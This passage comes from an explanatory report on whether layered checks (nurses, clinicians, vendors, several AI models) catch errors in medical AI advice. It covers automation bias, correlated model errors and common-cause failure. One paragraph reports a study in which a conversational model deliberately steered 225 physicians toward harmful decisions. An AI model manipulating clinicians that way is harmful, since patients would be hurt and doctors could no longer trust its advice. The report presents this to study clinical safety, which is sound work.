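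Staff may also disagree about what the second nurse is checking. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 English hospital trusts, describes one where, under the trust's policy, the second signature was meant to confirm that the right patient was getting the right drug at the right pump settings. Nurses there thought it confirmed only what was in the bag or syringe. Anyone who relied on the signature as the policy intended would have assumed that the second nurse had checked the pump, which she did not know she was supposed to do.

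In a practice exercise with opioids described in *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a proper double-check. Slightly under half checked the dose.

### What the reviews found

Two reviews failed to find good evidence that double-checking medicines works. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found too little evidence to support or reject the practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2019) reached much the same conclusion. Of the 13 studies it found, three were of good quality. One of those three showed fewer errors with double-checking, another showed no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks.

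*Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed nine studies from aviation, chemical manufacturing and psychology. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them. The collection is small, and because the chemical studies may well include the Berlin experiments, it shouldn't count as wholly separate evidence.

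Some evidence favors double-checking. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison in which nurses made 2.12 errors per thousand medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a reduction of nearly 30%. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that such a small absolute difference mattered clinically, but it might matter a great deal if the errors prevented were overdoses in children.

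The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which advises hospitals on preventing drug errors, replied to Koyama and colleagues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*. It argued that a shortage of good studies is no reason to give up independent double-checks used judiciously. This seems right, since only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The reviews therefore mostly show that double-checking as hospitals practise it has no proven benefit, and they don't establish what a truly independent check would achieve.

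### Inspectors who did not slacken

Bertović expected to find loafing among people who inspect metal for hidden flaws, but found none. She asked 29 people, mostly trainee inspectors, to find and measure flaws in ultrasound images of copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. Each did the task twice, once when told they were working alone and once when told a partner would repeat the work afterwards. They did equally well both times, missing about one flaw out of 37.

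In a second experiment, 55 people checked a report supposedly written by an earlier inspector. Some were told that this inspector had many years of experience. Bertović expected this to make them careless, but it made no detectable difference. The checkers found flaws missing from the report and removed false alarms, but they made sizing errors about as often as the earlier inspector. A wrong number in a report that looks complete may be harder to spot than a missing entry, which would matter for anyone checking doses.

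Bertović acknowledges weaknesses in these experiments. Doing the same task twice in a session gave participants little reason to change their approach. They took part alongside classmates or colleagues, whom they may not have wanted to let down. The supposedly expert report also contained 13 errors, more than she had intended, and most participants rated their own work above their partner's.

That last flaw may explain why her results differ from those in Berlin. People sometimes work harder to make up for a weak partner, especially when the task matters to them. Psychologists call this social compensation. Bertović's checkers followed someone who was visibly bad at the job, while Cymek and Manzey's followed someone who was nearly perfect. Bertović also describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people checking transcripts made more errors when they thought they were working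 with a reliable system. If this pattern holds in medicine, each improvement in an AI tool will make doctors less likely to catch the errors that remain.

### From laboratory pairs to separate organisations

The participants in these experiments were mostly students who worked for an hour or two and lost nothing if they missed a defect, and none of the experiments involved a journal, a software company and a hospital. People at work have professional duties and can lose their jobs, which should make them more careful. But *Lean back or lean in?* notes that people in a laboratory assume someone is observing them, so loafing may be worse where nobody is. The effect probably has the same direction in a hospital, but it would be a mistake to apply the 25% from Berlin there.

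Social loafing is about individual effort, so it may well affect the volunteer who screens a preprint or the doctor who reads an answer. Companies decide whether to check by setting budgets and writing contracts, and the volunteer's dilemma is a better guide to those decisions, despite its simplifications. The partners in the Berlin experiments also knew that they had the same task. But in a medical chain, the preprint server screens for ethics statements and the vendor matches sentences to sources, so a doctor who relies on them may be counting on a check that neither intended to make.

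The nearest real comparison is in nuclear power. German safety rules require the plant's owner and an authorised inspector to carry out manual ultrasonic tests on certain reactor parts independently. Bertović writes that the two inspectors work without seeing each other's results, then discuss them until they sufficiently agree. They work for separate organisations, and each organisation knows exactly what the other is supposed to do. However, the inspectors often know each other and have probably seen earlier inspection results, and an expert told Bertović that some plants don't ensure full independence. She also heard that in other industries a supervisor often looks only at the report and not at the metal. She did not measure whether the two nuclear inspectors look less carefully because each knows the other will look too.

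## Why clinicians and patients accept wrong machine advice

The vendors' terms of use leave the last check on the antibiotic dose to the doctor who reads it. The machine advising her has probably been right every time she has used it this week. Psychologists have studied people in this position for decades, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently in medicine. They have found that people often accept a machine's mistakes even when they have the means to notice them.

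### Errors of omission and commission

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on two overlapping problems, automation complacency and automation bias. Complacency may have affected the students who checked circuit boards after the robot. People show automation bias when they follow a machine's advice instead of checking for themselves, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

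Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's advice despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, an experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid missed events that it did not announce, and followed its recommendations even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring.

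On the children's ward, a doctor would make an error of omission if the AI tool didn't mention the child's kidney problem and she didn't look for one. She would make an error of commission if she prescribed 200 mg three times a day even though the drug's information sheet gave a third of that.

Complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once, according to Parasuraman and Manzey. A busy person watches whatever is most likely to go wrong, and so pays less attention to a machine with a good record. Experts become complacent too, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments with 239 people on criminal justice decisions. Those who had first seen the machine make a run of correct decisions did poorly when it made a mistake.

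Some medical tools are now reliable enough to have this effect. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of African primary care, evaluators found made-up or clinically inaccurate content in 50 of 1,469 answers (3.4%). One answer interpreted "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", an error any clinician would notice. Another treated an oxygen reading as abnormal when it was normal for Nairobi's altitude. That error is much easier to miss when there are about 28 sound answers for every faulty one.

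### A diagnosis backed by a test that nobody had reported

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained doctors would resist bad advice. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions or ignore them. Half the physicians got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

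*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A woman of 55 had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited an electrical test of her muscles that did not appear in the case. A physician could have caught the error by rereading the case.

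Physicians who received only unaltered suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received altered suggestions in three of their six cases. On a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%. Since the second group had sound advice for the other three cases, the loss on the altered cases was presumably about twice the gap between the groups. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

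Bihorac points out that everyone in this trial took the training course, so the trial can't support Ashoo's claim, in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026), that the training made no difference. It shows only that 20 hours of training was not enough. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians were shown systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

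Experience partly protects clinicians from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

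*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested 225 physicians with a model that deliberately steered them towards harmful choices. They made harmful decisions 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the same model was meant to help, and experience gave no clear protection. Because the study tested manipulation, it is weak evidence of how often doctors would accept a model's unintentional errors.

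Some evidence from real clinics is reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who did not, and found no detectable difference. The doctors who had the assessment were evidently not just copying it. But the comparison didn't examine what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

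### When AI help improves accuracy

Doctors can make some new mistakes when they use an AI system and still do better overall. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians who work in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system the researchers had built, along with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

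Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The researchers planted no errors, because CORA made enough of its own. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
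| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

With CORA's help, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This benefits patients on average, though not those whose doctors abandoned a right answer.

The table also shows how well the physicians checked CORA's advice. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those, about a third. But they also finished with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. A physician who copied CORA every time would have scored 87.5%.

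Doctors can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Medical Economics describes a well-documented tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate, which it says is strongest among highly trained experts. Telling doctors to be more suspicious of AI in general could therefore cause more errors than it prevents. They need to be suspicious of the wrong answers in particular, which is much harder.

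The questions were exam-style, with no patient to examine, and the researchers told the physicians not to look anything up elsewhere. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice. The study may also make doctors look better than they would in practice, because everyone had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's. A doctor who asks about a dose because she doesn't know it has no answer of her own to compare with the machine's.

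### Reading the source can make things worse

Chanda and colleagues also looked at what made physicians abandon a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one. When physicians thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers came with convincing passages, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

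Citations also made physicians more likely to accept CORA's answer when it was right. Physicians who had started with a wrong answer switched to CORA's right one 76.9% of the time if a cited passage seemed to support it, and 34% of the time if none did.

The usual advice is to open the source, and these physicians had to rate every source passage, with software highlighting the relevant sentences for them. The researchers suspect that many passages were on the right subject but didn't establish the answer, and that physicians could not reliably tell them from passages that did.

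They also write that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer, but sources can be wrong. A doctor who opened the antibiotic paper would correctly conclude that it supports the AI's answer, and would probably feel surer of a dose that is three times too high.

### Do two sets of errors cancel out?

A late 2026 paper in JAMA Internal Medicine argues against a common defence of pairing a doctor with a chatbot, that each will catch the other's mistakes. Seugling (2026), summarising the paper in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, writes that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's "stack" rather than cancel out.

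The errors of a person and a model can cancel out only if they differ, and research suggests they may not. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports a study in which language models showed the same kinds of bias as doctors, in many cases more strongly. A model can also pick up an error from the person using it. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, six models answered exam questions in simulated consultations. Their accuracy barely changed in ordinary conversation but dropped markedly when the simulated patient's biases entered the exchange.

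A doctor could steer a chatbot toward her own diagnosis without meaning to. If she already suspects pneumonia, she may type in mainly the findings that fit it, and the chatbot will probably suggest pneumonia. Its answer looks like a second opinion, but it is based on the findings she chose to enter.

The dermatology results only partly fit the argument. Physicians never ended up with the right answer when they and CORA were both wrong at first, but they did in 141 of 219 decisions when just one of them was right at first. Disagreement can help by giving the doctor a reason to look again. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* reports a similar view from Rodman and Zwaan, who want researchers to study how working with AI can stimulate critical thinking. Errors do seem to compound when doctor and machine share them, because there is then no disagreement to prompt a check.

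### An hour a day

Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool 20 questions a day and needs three minutes to open a cited source and find the relevant passage. Checking every answer would take her an hour a day.

Doctors seldom have an hour to check advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with written cases, physicians took a median of 106 seconds to decide how to treat a complex case. Looking up one source would take longer than that.

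AI doesn't reliably save time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and the others averaged 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer.

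Checking also becomes less rewarding as the tool improves. If a share p of answers is wrong, and the three-minute check always exposes a wrong one, the doctor makes 1/p checks on average for each error she finds:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks per error found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 30 minutes |
| 3.4%, as in the African study | 29 | 1 hour 28 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 5 hours |
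| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 hours |

A doctor can reasonably stop checking a tool that is wrong once in a thousand answers. At three minutes each, checking a thousand answers takes 50 hours, and she could probably help her patients more by spending that time on something else. But if the one wrong answer is an overdose for a child, catching it may well be worth 50 hours. The sensible compromise is to check only the answers that could do serious harm. If four of her 20 questions are about doses, checking those answers takes 12 minutes.

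Doctors may not be good at this kind of selection. Ashoo describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians looked for hallucinations in medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify, so they may be less likely to check the answers that most need checking.

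Nobody seems to have published figures on how often clinicians open the sources behind an AI answer. Vendors could easily find out, since their software can count clicks. A hospital could reasonably ask for these figures before buying, to see whether the citations work as a safeguard in practice.

Three minutes is also optimistic. Ashoo divides verification into confirming that the source contains the claim, judging whether the model has interpreted the source properly, and deciding whether the conclusion follows and suits this patient. Opening the paper covers only the first. He asks why a physician would use AI if she had to read the studies and work out the conclusion herself. One answer is that she can check some claims without redoing the research. For many questions about doses, the drug's information sheet would be faster and more reliable than the paper.

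### Patients with nobody in between

Patients who ask a chatbot directly have no clinician to catch its mistakes. An experiment with 477 American adults, published in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how readily people believe false health advice. This account is based on an article in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026).

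Researchers at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University told participants they were testing Aida, a new health assistant based on ChatGPT. In fact, the researchers had scripted the conversation and put false claims in it. Some participants got a chatty Aida that greeted them, made small talk, remembered what they had said and displayed its replies letter by letter. Others got a plain version.

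People who talked to the chatty version of Aida were less likely to see it as cold and mechanical, and this was associated with greater trust in its answers, including the false ones. They did not think it was more accurate or objective. This kind of trust doesn't seem to depend on believing that the chatbot is accurate, so a warning that chatbots make mistakes might not reduce it much.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the claims. Some had no way to check, some saw a button for checking that didn't work, some had to use a working button, and some could choose whether to use it. The broken button made almost no difference to trust. That is mild evidence against Peng and Feng's suggestion that merely seeing a citation may reassure people, although a button and a citation are different things. People who checked found the information much less credible, but only 61 of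 the 122 who could choose pressed the button.

A parent with a sick child has more reason to check than a volunteer in an experiment. But the volunteers could get an answer at once by pressing a button, while a parent would have to find a reliable source and understand it. Aida's claims were also false by design. Most checks of a real chatbot would confirm what it said, and after enough confirmations people might stop checking.

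Patients can also lead a chatbot to a wrong answer, as the simulated consultations suggest. Osmanovic Thunström did this on purpose with her questions about pink eyelids.

### Whether a human in the loop is a check

Hospitals and vendors often say their systems have a "human in the loop", meaning that a person reviews the machine's output before anyone acts on it. Ashoo quotes a 2024 policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors: "The physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". This makes physicians accountable for the machine's errors without giving them a way to find those errors.

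In the dermatology study, the human reviewers stopped about a third of the wrong answers. They had time set aside, specialist knowledge and the cited text in front of them, all of which a doctor on a busy ward may lack.

Checking each dose of the antibiotic takes a few minutes, and the hospital has to allow for that time in the doctor's workload. If it buys the tool to help doctors see more patients, and plans their day accordingly, the time for checking has already gone to the extra patients.

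The doctor also needs to know enough to suspect an error. A paediatrician who often prescribes the drug might see at once that 600 mg a day is a lot for a 20 kg child. A junior doctor on her first night shift might not, and she is more likely to have asked the AI, so the check is weakest among the doctors who use its answers most.

Finally, she needs evidence other than the paper that contains the mistake. US rules on medical software consider whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, but here the basis is a table with a typing error. She would need the drug's information sheet or the trial protocol, which the researchers may not have made public. If neither helps, she can phone the hospital pharmacist, who has other references and probably knows the usual dose but may not be on duty.

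## How much protection several layers of checking give

Phoning the pharmacist adds one more layer to the chain. Several layers protect well if they miss different claims, but they often miss the same ones. This weakens a common defense of such chains, which is that if the referees miss the wrong dose, the vendor, the doctor or the pharmacist may still catch it.

### Slices and holes

The best-known picture of layered safety is the Swiss cheese model, from the British psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each barrier against harm to a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes in it. A hazard that gets through one slice usually stops at another, and harm occurs when holes in many slices briefly line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a short guide from the US agency for healthcare quality, applies this to surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices include conventions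 for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon and patient sign the correct site when they first meet, and a final check in the operating room.

Reason traces the holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, such as a slip, a lapse or a skipped procedure. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and can lie dormant for years. Some, such as understaffing on a ward, make errors more likely. Others create lasting weaknesses, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

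In Lacey v. State Farm, the associate who didn't look up the cases cited in the outline committed an active failure. K&L Gates's AI policy didn't cover text emailed from outside the firm, and that gap was a latent condition.

Reason argued against blaming an accident on the last person to make a mistake, and wanted investigators to ask how and why the defences had failed. He did not offer a way to calculate how likely all the defences are to fail at once, so a hospital can't use his model to work out how many it needs. The model also treats every defence as present, so it leaves out checks that are missing because everyone assumes someone else is doing them.

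### Objections to the model

*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), a history of the Swiss cheese model and its critics, reports that Reason developed the model over about ten years, with direct influence from John Wreathall. A common objection is that the picture is static, with fixed slices and fixed holes. The drawing can't show movement, but Reason partly answers the objection in his text, where he writes that the holes, unlike those in cheese, are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location". In a retrieval index, for example, a hole opens when a journal retracts a paper and closes when the vendor next updates its records.

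Critics also complain that the model is vague about what a hole is. Reason names many kinds, from fatigue to unworkable procedures, but after an accident an investigator could call almost anything that went wrong a hole. Defenders usually reply that the model is a general picture for each industry to fill in, as AHRQ does for surgery. That is reasonable for teaching, but it doesn't much help a journal editor choose between paying for a second referee and buying software that checks references.

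For a chained AI deployment, the most important objection to the model is that it includes little about how the layers affect one another. Reason's latent conditions partly answer this, since one decision, such as cutting staff, can open holes in several slices at once. But the model doesn't account for the way adding one slice can weaken another. Both effects can greatly reduce the protection that extra layers give.

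### Multiplying the miss rates

The case for many layers is that independent checks rarely all fail at once. If one component fails one time in ten, two independent components both fail one time in 100, and three all fail one time in 1,000. Five such layers would let through one false claim in 100,000. Cymek and colleagues explain this reasoning for two and three components, then test whether people behave this way.

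A layer lowers the combined miss rate only if it checks facts. A preprint server that just looks for an ethics statement has a 100% miss rate for wrong doses, so including it in the multiplication doesn't change the result. If four layers screen for other things and one checks facts, the chain catches only the factual errors that one layer catches.

The layers must also miss claims independently, so that knowing the referees missed a claim wouldn't help you predict whether the doctor will miss it too. Separate offices and employers don't guarantee this.

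### When some claims are harder than others

Software engineers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. They hoped that versions of a program written separately by several teams would rarely fail on the same input, so a computer could run them all and compare the results. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that separately written programs can still fail together because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

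The same reasoning applies to claims. Let θ be the chance that a checker misses a particular false claim. θ is low for an obvious mistake and high for a subtle one. If two similar checkers work separately on one claim, they both miss it with probability θ². Averaged over all false claims, this gives:

- chance that both miss = mean of θ² = (mean θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what simple multiplication predicts. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between claims, and is zero only if all claims are equally hard. Otherwise, both checkers miss the same claim more often than multiplication predicts, even if they have no contact with each other.

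Suppose that 90% of false claims are easy, with θ = 0.1, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.9. The mean is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the variance is 0.0576. Two checkers both miss 0.0324 + 0.0576 = 9% of false claims, nearly three times the 3.2% that multiplication gives. For n layers, the true figure is 0.9 × 0.1^n + 0.1 × 0.9^n:

| Layers | False claims that pass, by simple multiplication | False claims that actually pass |
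|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.58% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 5.9% |
| 10 | less than 0.00001% | 3.5% |

With five layers, a manager who multiplied the miss rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300. The early layers remove nearly all the easy claims, so after two layers, hard claims make up 90% of what is left. The third layer therefore misses 82% of the claims that reach it, although it would miss only 18% of a fresh batch.

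Adding a checker who finds different claims hard helps much more. Suppose an ordinary checker, who misses 18% of false claims, works with a second who has other evidence and misses 10% of every kind of false claim. Together they pass 0.18 × 0.1 = 1.8% of false claims. It would take 17 ordinary checkers to do better.

### What every layer misses

False claims that look scholarly are hard for most layers to catch. A preprint screener, a filter for training text and a busy doctor all treat medical vocabulary and a tidy reference list as good signs. Malkoç calls the use of such language to protect a false claim "clinical language shielding" in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* (2026). The article is conceptual, but Mount Sinai's test with altered discharge notes supports the idea.

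Layers protect even less when they check against the same source. The vendor's software and a doctor who opens the cited paper both check the antibiotic dose against the table that contains the error. Anyone who checks only against that paper will miss the error, so θ is 1 for them.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several barriers fail at once for the same reason. NASA's *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* explains that redundancy cannot reduce the total chance of failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. If 2% of wrong doses come from errors in the only source anyone consults, at least 2% will get through, however many people consult it.

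Layers can also share a model. A vendor may use one copy of a language model to write answers and another to check them, or sample several answers and trust the most common one. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions with eight sampled answers each. On the hardest set, all eight answers agreed immediately on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

The researchers then tried to break up the agreement. Telling the model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 majority answers on one test. Supplying retrieved evidence against the answer overturned between 14.0% and 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, depending on the test, and between 3.3% and 5.5% of the right ones. New evidence evidently changed some answers where an instruction to be sceptical did not, but most of the wrong answers stayed the same.

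### How often different models make the same mistake

Over the past two years, researchers have measured how much it helps to check facts with a second company's model, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Mistakes in the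 answer key may account for some of this, because good models would all give the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Specialised subjects show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult cases from real patients. All seven failed 11 of them, and six chose the same operation for a patient who didn't need surgery. The researchers conclude that asking a second vendor "is not really a second opinion". However, they chose the cases for their difficulty. On average, two systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, modestly more than the 66.8% expected if they had failed independently.

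**What nine opinions are worth.** Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to what software does when it checks an answer against its source. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

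- effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Answers counted as right if they matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of these errors are matters of opinion.

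The invented figures for easy and hard claims imply a correlation of 0.39 between two checkers' misses, almost the same as Kohli measured. The models in Kohli's study had error rates above 18%, so the example doesn't describe them, but it doesn't exaggerate how strongly errors can be correlated.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. Chen had expected about 2.3%, based on the correlations between pairs of models, but an average over pairs can hide a few problems that every model fails. Because 17 is a small number, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Stronger models have come out since, and they will presumably solve some of the 17.

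**Whether a different company helps.** Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim in terms of their error rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their errors:

- chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, then 0.5% get past both when their errors are independent. If the first checker also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, 5% get past both, ten times as many.

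The researchers tested 15 models that anyone can download. They took a verdict from each model's internal activity and compared pairs from the same family with pairs from different families. The correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when the families differed, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The models' individual accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation, so a buyer who picks a less accurate second model for variety may gain nothing.

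When the researchers used the models' written answers instead, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair agreed on was false in three of the datasets, and less than 3% was false on simple facts. The researchers had switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that have it, so a hospital using the best current models should see less false agreement.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both models a claim and its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. This method would miss the error in the antibiotic dose if both models consistently accepted the wrong figure and rejected the right one.

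A second model can still help. For 98.4% of the questions in the test on Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. A majority vote scored only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, because the majority often outvoted models that were right. A hospital would do better to have a person check the answer when models disagree than to take a majority vote.

A doctor may be a more independent check on a model than another model is. In the dermatology study, the physicians' first answers and CORA's answers were both wrong in 44 of 736 decisions; independent errors would have produced about 27 such cases. The correlation between their errors was 0.15, well below the 0.39 among Kohli's models. This result comes from one system and exam-style questions. The physicians also answered before they saw CORA's advice, and a doctor who reads the advice first loses much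 of that independence.

There are also reasons to expect doctors and models to fail on different cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) links doctors' errors to burnout, fatigue and the diagnoses they have seen recently, whereas a model's accuracy can change when the same facts appear in a different order. But models learn from text that doctors wrote and may pick up the same misleading rules of thumb. The paper therefore recommends that hospitals test both on the same cases.

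### One source that looks like two

Checkers who share an error may not notice, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Suppose a nurse asks the AI tool about the antibiotic and copies the wrong dose it gives into the ward's handbook, which the hospital puts online and the retrieval vendor indexes. The next doctor who asks gets an answer that cites a journal article and a hospital handbook. The two sources come from unconnected organisations, but both doses go back to the same typing error.

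The handbook copied an answer that came from the article, so whenever the article is wrong, the handbook is too. If the article has a 10% chance of giving a wrong dose, the chance that both are wrong is also 10%. It would be 1% if the sources were independent and each had a 10% chance of error, so a doctor who treats them as independent will underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

The Cureus paper gave bixonimania this kind of false corroboration by citing the hoax. An AI answer makes false corroboration easier, because whoever copies the answer may leave out its references. The handbook then appears to record the ward's own experience. Similarly, if one doctor copies a dose from the AI tool into a patient's notes, the next doctor may mistake it for a colleague's decision.

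Somebody has to trace each reference back to check whether it has evidence of its own, such as a different trial, because citation precision and recall don't measure this. For the handbook, that check might mean asking the nurse.

People can also create false corroboration on purpose. Malkoç describes a "synthetic chorus effect", in which someone uses AI to produce, within hours, copied websites, patient testimonials and social media profiles to support one false claim. He does not measure how often this happens or how well it works. A retrieval system that treats the number of matching pages as a sign of reliability would be an easy target.

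### When another checker makes things worse

The calculations so far assume that adding a checker does not affect the existing ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan challenged this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on whether nuclear sites should add guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply by Bunn (2004), sets out the assumptions behind Sagan's calculation. They are that one guard alone is 75% effective, and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points because the guards rely on one another.

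If n guards each have effectiveness e, and they fail independently, the whole force succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. Bunn also tried a milder assumption, that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The formula gives:

| Guards | Each loses 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
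| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

On Sagan's assumptions, two guards are best and five are worse than one. With Bunn's changes, protection either levels off at a high value or declines slowly as the force grows. Bunn finds it implausible that guards become useless at six, since many sites employ far more than that. He points out that nobody has published data on how protection actually changes with the number of guards, and suggests collecting it from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage.

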